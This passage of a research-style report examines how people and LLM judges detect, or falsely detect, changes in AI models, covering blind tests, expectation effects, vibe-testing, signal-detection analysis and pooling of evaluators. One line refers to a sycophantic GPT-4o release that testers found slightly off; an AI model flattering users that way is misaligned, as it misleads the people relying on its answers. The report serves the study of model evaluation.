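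Every pair of groups contained a real difference, so the 54% is not a false alarm rate in the usual sense. The figure also comes mostly from people with little technical experience. About half used language models at least once or twice a month, and 87% had never programmed. The published results don't show whether the more frequent users made fewer false reports.

### Guessing when a model had changed

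Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, included cases in which nothing had changed. They asked 252 online workers to identify people in American Civil War photographs with face-recognition software. Each worker did eight searches, and the software used either an older or a newer model, chosen at random, for each one. After every search but the first, the worker said whether the model was the same as last time.

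Workers said "different" in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.1, or effectively zero. People who couldn't tell the difference and said "different" about 60% of the time would produce nearly the same figures, although Mohanty and colleagues describe the workers as better at identifying changes than at recognising that a model had stayed the same.

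The number of possible matches was a good clue to whether the model had changed. The older model returned 378 on average and the newer one 20, and the page showed the number for both searches. The workers relied instead on how accurate each search had seemed, but that also depended on the photograph, which was nearly always a new one.

Workers gave the newer model an average accuracy rating of 34 and the older one 18, on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which was which. They apparently noticed some of the improvement even though they could not say when the model had changed.

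The 62% is probably much higher than the rate in everyday use. The researchers asked about a change after every search, and the model had changed more than half the time, whereas most chatbot users see few updates and nobody prompts them to look for one. The result also comes from face recognition and may not carry over to language models.

In a second study, ten active users of a Civil War photo-identification website tried both models for two weeks, switching between them with a labelled button. They generally preferred the newer model, but their explanations conflicted. One thought the older model was slower, apparently because it returned a longer list, although the two took the same time. Even practised users of the site can therefore hold false beliefs about a known change. The study had no unchanged cases, so it didn't measure their false alarm rate.

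### How an unchanged model can seem to get worse

A user may see an unchanged model fail more often because their tasks have become harder. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If 20% of a user's tasks are hard, the model will fail on 10% of all tasks. If early success encourages the user to raise the share of hard tasks to 60%, the failure rate doubles to 20%. The user may not notice the shift in their own requests, especially if it happens over months.

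Longer use also reveals more of a model's faults. If a model has 20 recurring faults, each of which appears in 1% of answers, a user will have seen about eight of them after 50 answers and nearly all 20 after 500. Faults that the user first sees later can look like the result of an update. Heavy users encounter this problem sooner than occasional ones.

Novelty can also wear off. A new model's good answers may surprise people at first but probably won't after a while, whereas its mistakes remain annoying. This may partly explain why Chatbot Arena voters grew harsher towards unchanged models, though no experiment here isolates the effect of novelty.

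### What people expect

An announcement or rumour can change people's judgement of a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 online workers one of six GPT and Claude models to use. Participants first saw a page that introduced the model with a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

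Before using the model, people who expected it to be stronger rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected it to be weaker. Everyone then used it to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap in ratings narrowed with use but didn't close.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on how it was described. Changes in their ratings were linked to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not significantly to the quality of their work. This last result calls for some caution because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human ones (about 0.3).

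Both good and bad publicity could therefore lead to complaints. A rumour that a provider has weakened its model is like the description of a weaker model, so people who hear it may judge the same answers more harshly. Overselling has a delayed effect, since people who expected a stronger model lowered their ratings after using it, although even those with an accurate description lowered theirs slightly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* recommends that companies announce only the capabilities users can access at launch.

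Expectations also changed what people typed. On the acronym task, those who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, while those who expected a weaker one wrote longer messages and worked with it more collaboratively. After a rumour about a model, users might get different answers because they have changed how they write their prompts.

How often participants used chatbots made no significant difference to these effects. This is the most direct evidence here on whether heavy users resist suggestion, and it gives no sign that they do. But the study measured general chatbot use rather than long experience with the model in question, and a sample of this size could miss a moderate difference. Participants also rated a model and were not asked whether it had changed.

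Other experiments used a sham AI system as a placebo. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles. Some were first told, falsely, that an AI system would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty. Those who believed this rated their performance more highly than the others did, but made about as many errors.

Being told that a system uses AI does not always affect people's performance or opinions. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people responded faster and performed better when they thought a fake AI system was helping them, even when researchers had told them to expect it to work badly. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected an ordinary computer mouse to work better when its label said it was AI-assisted, but the label changed neither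 their measured performance nor their opinion afterwards. False expectations about a mouse may be easier to correct because it is familiar and its results are immediate. The quality of a long chatbot answer is much harder to check.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

Experienced people can also misjudge how a tool affects their work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

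The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR estimated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable. Some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. The slowdown found in early 2025 may well not occur with later tools.

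The trial tested whether developers could judge a tool's effect on their speed. They were not asked to detect a change between versions, so the trial did not measure their false alarm rate for updates. It is still a reason for caution about experts' impressions, because the developers did each task only once, either with or without the tool, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. A user who thinks a model was better last month makes a similar comparison from memory.

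### How users test models themselves

Many people who suspect a change test the model themselves. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about "vibe-testing", which means judging a model informally with one's own prompts. Almost all the volunteers were technical people, and nearly half were AI specialists. Of the 51, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, but the figure would probably be lower among ordinary users.

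Of the survey respondents who described their methods, about 73% tried tasks from their own work and 65% compared answers from different models. Only 39% ran the same prompt more than once, and the same share kept a small set of personal test prompts. None of the methods listed involved hiding which model wrote an answer.

Repeating prompts matters because a small test can give a false alarm. Suppose someone has ten prompts and an unchanged model gets each one right 80% of the time. If that person runs the set once before a rumour that the model has changed and once after, the second run will have at least two fewer correct answers about one time in five.

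Itzhak and colleagues also built a more structured version of vibe-testing. It turns a short description of a user into a list of preferences, rewrites standard programming problems to suit that user, and has language models judge two models' answers from the user's point of view. The judges see each pair in both orders, since the order can affect their choice. If only one answer works, that answer wins. The researchers tested it on four imaginary users. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company.

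| Imaginary user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The beginner's preference between the two models reversed when the problems were rewritten, even though the models stayed the same. A real user who starts to phrase requests differently, or moves to another kind of project, might likewise change their mind about a model that hasn't changed. However, the figures come from AI judges. Six graduate students who checked a sample agreed well with the judges on the original problems, but the results for the rewritten ones were inconclusive.

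The structured version makes the prompts and criteria explicit, so another person can repeat the test. Its main experiment used only one answer per prompt, although some partial repeats gave similar results. Someone who uses the method but knows which answers come from the "new" version can still favour the answers they expect to be better. Blinding removes that problem, but a sound test also needs repeated answers to account for chance variation.

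### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous programmer built after ChatGPT switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Visitors saw pairs of answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They chose the answer they preferred over several rounds, then learned which model they had favoured. The early results that people posted on social media were split, with a slight majority preferring one model.

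The site tested restricted versions of both models. In First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025), its creator explains that both were told to give short answers without formatting, "because otherwise it’s too easy to see which one is which". GPT-5 also did no extended reasoning. These restrictions made the blinding more effective, but they removed differences that users would have encountered in ChatGPT. Someone with no preference on the site could still have been right that the new model felt different in ChatGPT.

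The voters chose to take part, and some then chose to post their results, so the posts can't show what share of ChatGPT users preferred either model. People are also more likely to post striking results. If 1,000 people guessed at random in a 20-round test, about 12 would choose the same model at least 16 times, and a post from any of them would look like good evidence of a firm preference.

Consistent votes can show that some people prefer the old model even when they don't know its name. But every pair came from two different models, so the votes can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

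The data company Surge AI ran a more controlled comparison. Its evaluators chatted with both models at once under random labels, assessed each on 13 aspects of personality, such as tone and emotional intelligence, and gave reasons. They then rated their overall preference on a seven-point scale. According to a summary in Plushcap's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy*, 490 evaluators had 850 conversations and slightly preferred GPT-4o. Recruiting evaluators avoids relying on people who post only striking results, but the comparison still tested preference.

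Users may rank a model lower even if it has not become less capable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown insights GPT-5* reports that users ranked GPT-5 lower as its thinking effort rose, even though extra effort is meant to improve the answers. If a provider raised the effort setting, users might sincerely report that the model had got worse. They would have detected a real change but could be wrong about its effect on accuracy.

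### Do experts and heavy users raise fewer false alarms?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people report language model updates that did not happen. The two experiments that counted false reports used online workers and didn't compare experts with other people. The practised readers in Russell and colleagues' study rarely mistook human articles for AI text, but that skill may not help them recognise when a model has stayed the same.

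Experts and heavy users should have a lower rate of false reports because they are familiar with a model's ordinary variation, but they may also encounter rare faults sooner and hear more rumours, which could raise the rate.

People who often consider whether a model has changed may raise more false alarms in total than casual users, even if their false alarm rate is lower. Someone who considers it every day, and is wrongly convinced 2% of the time, will raise about seven false alarms a year. A casual user who considers it once a month, with a false alarm rate of 10%, will raise about one.

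## How can an evaluator effect be tested?

An evaluator effect is a difference in results caused by who is judging rather than what they are judging. Usability researchers, who study how easy products are to use, have measured it since the 1990s by asking several people to look for faults in the same design. They study how people find faults rather than detect changes, but their work shows what a test of AI evaluators needs to measure.

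### Sixteen faults in a telephone bank

In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked three groups to find faults in an automated telephone bank. Everyone read the same printed dialogue, in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between accounts and learns only at the end that they don't have access to that function.

| Share who found the fault | 31 computer science students | 19 usability specialists | 14 specialists in both usability and telephone systems |
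|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 16 faults | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The error message comes too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| The customer must press # when there is no need | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| The error message offers no solution | 6% | 11% | 21% |

Specialists found more faults than students, and specialists who also knew telephone systems found more still. But these are only hit rates, and someone who criticised every line of the dialogue would have scored close to 100%. The figures therefore can't show how much of the specialists' lead came from a greater readiness to criticise.

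Experienced people also disagree with one another. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same videos of people using a product. Of the 93 problems the evaluators reported, only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were each found by only one person. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise in *What you get is what you see* with 19 experienced professionals in two groups, and each person reported on average about a third of the problems their group found. In the eleven studies reviewed in *The evaluator effect* (2003), average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

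When two evaluators disagree, one may have missed a real fault or the other may have reported a false one. These studies can't show which happened, because nobody planted the faults. An experiment with AI models can avoid this problem, since the researchers can choose how a model's behaviour changes.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether training or a bonus helps people notice that a model has begun to give wrong doses of medicine. They could proceed as follows:

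1. Collect normal answers in advance from an open model, so that no provider can alter it halfway through. Let every evaluator read 30 of them, labelled as normal.
2. Prepare 40 trials, each with ten new answers. In 20 trials, plant a wrong dose in one, two, four or eight of the ten answers, with five trials at each size. Leave the other 20 trials unchanged, including any mistakes that the model ordinarily makes.
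3. Hide which trials are which, both from the evaluators and from the staff who run the sessions.
4. Give every group the same prompts and three minutes per trial, then ask whether the model has changed.
5. Divide the evaluators at random into four groups: training with a bonus, training without one, a bonus without training, and neither.
6. Repeat the experiment with a change in tone.

The time limit matters because a group that read for longer would have more evidence. The bonus should reward hits and correct rejections equally, so that it does not make people more willing to report a change. It also helps to include a few questions that any attentive reader could answer. Milička and colleagues added three pairs of texts to their test and asked what each pair had been about.

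The change in tone helps test why lessons about medicine doses might improve detection. If the lessons help people detect wrong doses but not a colder tone, the benefit probably comes from subject knowledge. If they help equally with both, people may simply have learned to read more carefully.

### Why recruiting experts is not enough

A simpler test would compare pharmacists with members of the public, but it could not show how much of any advantage came from the pharmacists' training. Pharmacists also differ from other people in age, education, pay and interest in the subject, and some may have chosen the job because they were already good at spotting small errors.

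In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) came close to separating ability from training. They compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. Without training, super-recognisers correctly identified 41% of AI-generated faces as fake, while two groups of ordinary people identified 30% and 31%. Five minutes of training, with examples of common flaws and feedback on practice faces, improved both super-recognisers and ordinary people by a similar amount, so selection and training seemed to give separate advantages.

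However, Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained people separately instead of assigning them at random, and the groups differed in more than their training. In the version of the test that showed one face at a time, the untrained super-recognisers had scored higher on two earlier face tests than the trained ones. The researchers also excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognisers for failing attention checks, but only 7 of 83 trained ones.

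Random assignment removes such differences, except those due to chance. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 16 faces, randomly assigned them to training or a short break, and then had them judge another 16. The trained group then caught more fakes than the other group, but also called more real faces fake. Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused both differences, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in catching fakes came from greater sensitivity.

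The untrained group should get an equally long session on an irrelevant topic, because any lesson might make people try harder. A short course cannot reproduce ten years of professional practice, so researchers can also recruit pharmacists and randomly give half of them the extra training. But comparing pharmacists with the public will still mix the effects of training with differences in who becomes a pharmacist.

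### Separating sensitivity from readiness to report

A single regression can estimate both quantities for two groups:

Φ⁻¹(P(report change)) = a + b₁·change + b₂·group + b₃·change×group

Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as z. "Change" is +½ for a changed trial and −½ for an unchanged one, and "group" is 1 for trained evaluators and 0 for untrained ones. With this coding, b₁ is the untrained group's sensitivity (d′) and a is the negative of its criterion (c). b₂ is how much lower the criterion is in the trained group than in the untrained group, and b₃ is how much higher the sensitivity is.

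Suppose untrained evaluators perform like Ruth, with 60% hits and 40% false alarms, and training raises hits to 70%. Whether this shows better detection depends on how training affects the false alarm rate.

| | Untrained | Trained, fewer false alarms | Trained, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |
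| b₂ | – | 0 | 0.26 |
| b₃ | – | 0.54 | 0.02 |

A clearly positive b₃ means training helped people tell changed trials from unchanged ones. If only b₂ differs from zero, training altered how readily they reported a change.

The ½ coding matters because, if the codes are 1 and 0 instead, b₂ compares only the two groups' false alarm rates. In the middle column it would then be −0.27, which could be mistaken for greater caution although c has not changed. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of when people expect antibiotics, used 1 and 0. Tops, Callens and colleagues (2014), in *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, recommend the ½ coding. They compared 100 students with dyslexia and 100 without, and found that those with dyslexia were less sensitive to spelling errors but placed their criterion no worse.

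The regression also needs random effects, which are terms for differences between evaluators and between prompts. Some people report changes more readily than others, and some prompts produce odd answers that make everyone suspicious. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how much these differences can matter. They use artificial data modelled on an experiment in which people watched videos and judged whether the speakers were lying. The data contain 4,240 judgements, 40 from each of 106 simulated participants. Average d′ was about zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If every judgement had been independent, the interval would have been only about 0.08 either side.

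The same example shows why bogus training is needed as a comparison. The imaginary participants had received training in reading emotions, bogus training or none. The probability that training improved sensitivity, compared with no training, was about 99% for both the real and the bogus kind. The data are artificial, so this isn't evidence about lie detection. But researchers who had compared only the real training with no training might have credited its content with a benefit that the bogus training also gave.

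### How many evaluators?

By the formula used earlier for refusal rates, distinguishing a group that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time takes about 350 independent judgements per group. If both groups have a neutral criterion, testing b₃ takes almost the same number, with half of the judgements made on unchanged trials.

Forty judgements by one person are not independent, because a good evaluator tends to be right on many of them. The intraclass correlation measures this. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in correct answers comes from lasting differences between people, so that evaluators' true scores typically lie about 11 percentage points from their group's average. The number of judgements has to rise by a factor of:

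1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

That makes about 1,040 judgements per group, or 27 evaluators with 40 trials each.

| Share correct in the two groups | Independent judgements per group | Evaluators per group, with 40 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 78 | 6 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 27 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 109 |

Six evaluators would be risky in practice because a single person whose skill collapses, as Evaluator 3's did in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, could decide the result. Longer tests help only up to a point. The middle row would still require about 21 evaluators with 100 trials each, and 18 even with unlimited trials.

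If researchers give one group training, one a bonus, one both and one neither, they can test training by comparing everyone who had it with everyone who did not. This takes 14 people per group, and the same 56 people can also be used to test the bonus. Camerer and Hogarth's distinction between effort and skill suggests that a bonus might help trained people more, since they have a skill to apply. Testing this would take a larger study, with about 54 people per group to show that training adds ten points more with a bonus than without one.

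None of these numbers accounts for differences between prompts. If everyone judges the same 40 trials, a larger group gives a more precise result for those trials but not for others. A better design draws a separate set of trials for each person in a group from a pool of several hundred prompts, then uses the same sets in every other group.

### When the judge changes

Researchers may also use a language model to grade answers, for instance to check how much damage a change has done. *LLM Judges as Raters* shows why they need to measure the judge too. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

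It measured severity and agreement separately. Severity is how far a judge's average grade is from the human average, and agreement is how closely the judge's grades rise and fall with the human ones. A judge who marks every essay 100 points lower than a colleague does is more severe, but the two agree perfectly. Severity is roughly comparable to an evaluator's criterion, and agreement to sensitivity.

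The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded 30 points above the human average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 189 points below it. Every judge's correlation with the human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations alone would not reveal this 219-point gap.

Updating a judge can create an apparent change in whatever it grades. Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than its predecessor. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils would have appeared to get much worse. The study's hypothesis was that updates would change severity but not agreement, but agreement also shifted in four of the five updates.

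Each judge in the study graded the same 12 essays at intervals to guard against unnoticed changes. In one check, Sonnet 4 graded none of them because the provider had restricted access to it. A later analysis outside the registered plan found that regrading 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five updates. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, required about 100 essays. All the models ran on one company's platform, so the figures may differ on other platforms.

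Human evaluators need a similar check because their standards can drift, as those of Chatbot Arena voters seem to have. Researchers can repeat some trials from the first session in the last one without telling the evaluators. If evaluators report more changes the second time in answers that had not changed, their criterion for reporting a change has probably shifted.

### A hidden switch for real users

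A laboratory test tells people to look for a change, and they have little else to do. An operator could test what people notice during ordinary work by asking users to agree that their model may change in the next eight weeks. A computer would then switch a random half of them to another version on random dates. At the end, all users would say whether their model had changed. The false alarm rate would be the share of unswitched users who reported a change.

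Each user gives only one verdict, so the analysis need not adjust for repeated judgements by the same person. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct would still take about 350 users in each group, such as daily and occasional users. The operator should also record how many answers each user received after the switch, to adjust for heavy users seeing more of them.

People who know that a switch is possible will probably report one more readily than other customers would. Comparing switched with unswitched users still allows an estimate of d′, but the hit rate would not apply to people who had no warning. Participants might also share their observations online. For a closed service, only a company that controls which version people receive can run the test.

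Participants have to consent to having the switch concealed from them. It is safest to switch between two versions the operator would be willing to offer anyway, since it is hard to justify secretly giving people a damaged model for real work. Participants should be able to leave and get their old version back at once, and the operator should tell them afterwards what happened. People who rely on the model for medical advice or in a crisis should not take part, and neither should people who are strongly attached to it, given how users reacted to losing GPT-4o. Even with these safeguards, a participant's clients and colleagues may depend on the model's answers without having agreed to the test.

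OpenAI's promised opt-in trials of new versions could be used for such a test if some volunteers stayed on the old version without knowing it.

### Scoring testers' doubts before a launch

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off. To find out how well such feelings predict bad launches, a company needs to record its testers' doubts about every launch. Before seeing the test results or talking to colleagues, each tester should write down whether they would hold the launch, how likely they think a serious fault is, and what seems wrong. The company should also decide beforehand what will count as a bad launch, such as one with a serious fault confirmed within 60 days.

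Suppose a tester has judged 40 launches, of which 8 turned out to be bad.

| | Tester had doubts | Tester had no doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad launches | 6 | 2 |
| Sound launches | 8 | 24 |

The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate 25%, so d′ is 1.35. This tester is useful, even though only 6 of the 14 doubts were right. The estimate is rough because there were so few bad launches, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.4. The probabilities add information because a tester who rarely votes to hold a launch may still give higher probabilities to bad launches.

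At GPT-4o's rate of about five major updates a year, 40 real launches would take eight years. The company can build a record sooner with dummy launches, in which testers receive either the current version under a new name or one with a known fault. Testers should know that some candidates are dummies, but not which. The renamed versions show how often testers see a difference when nothing has changed.

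A further difficulty is that when a tester's doubts stop a release, the company can't learn from users whether those doubts were justified. It therefore has to test blocked versions as thoroughly as released ones, or the record will omit the doubts it took most seriously.

### When pooling evaluators helps

In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) found that individual evaluators caught only 20–51% of the faults in four experiments, and proposed combining several people's reports. In the telephone-bank study, Nielsen counted a fault as found if anyone in a group had reported it. On average, three usability specialists together found 74% of the faults and five found 87%. Five students found 51%, less than the average for one specialist in both usability and telephone systems.

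If each student had an independent 22% chance of finding each fault, five of them together would have found 71%. They did worse because they mostly found the same obvious faults, and adding people helps less when they all miss the same ones.

Accepting every report also lets in every false alarm. The table shows what happens with five evaluators like Ruth who form independent impressions.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
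|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| Report if any of the five does | 99% | 92% | 0.90 |
| Report if at least three do | 68% | 32% | 0.95 |
| Average the five impressions | 71% | 29% | 1.13 |

The "any of the five" rule suits a search for faults when someone can easily check each report. Averaging is better for deciding whether a model has changed at all, and evaluators can approximate it by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

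The gain shrinks if the evaluators make the same errors, perhaps because they have read the same rumour. If their impressions of unchanged trials correlate at 0.5, averaging five of them gives a d′ of only 0.65, and adding more similar evaluators could not raise it above 0.72. Pooling works best when people use the model separately and see different answers. Asking one evaluator repeatedly is a poor substitute for pooling several. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging a model's repeated grades made them more consistent but did not bring them closer to the human grades.

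Pooling people's answers can even reduce accuracy when most people are wrong. Gray and colleagues found that untrained members of the public did worse than chance at recognising AI-generated faces. If each of five people is right 45% of the time, a majority vote is right only 41% of the time. This may help explain why only one of two earlier studies of such faces that Gray and colleagues cite found a benefit from pooling.

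Averaging a weak evaluator's impressions with a strong one's can also reduce sensitivity. For two people with d′ values of 1.5 and 0.5, a simple average gives a d′ of 1.41, which is worse than relying on the better evaluator alone. Weighting each person's impression in proportion to their d′ gives 1.58. A company that has scored its testers' past doubts already has a rough estimate of those weights.
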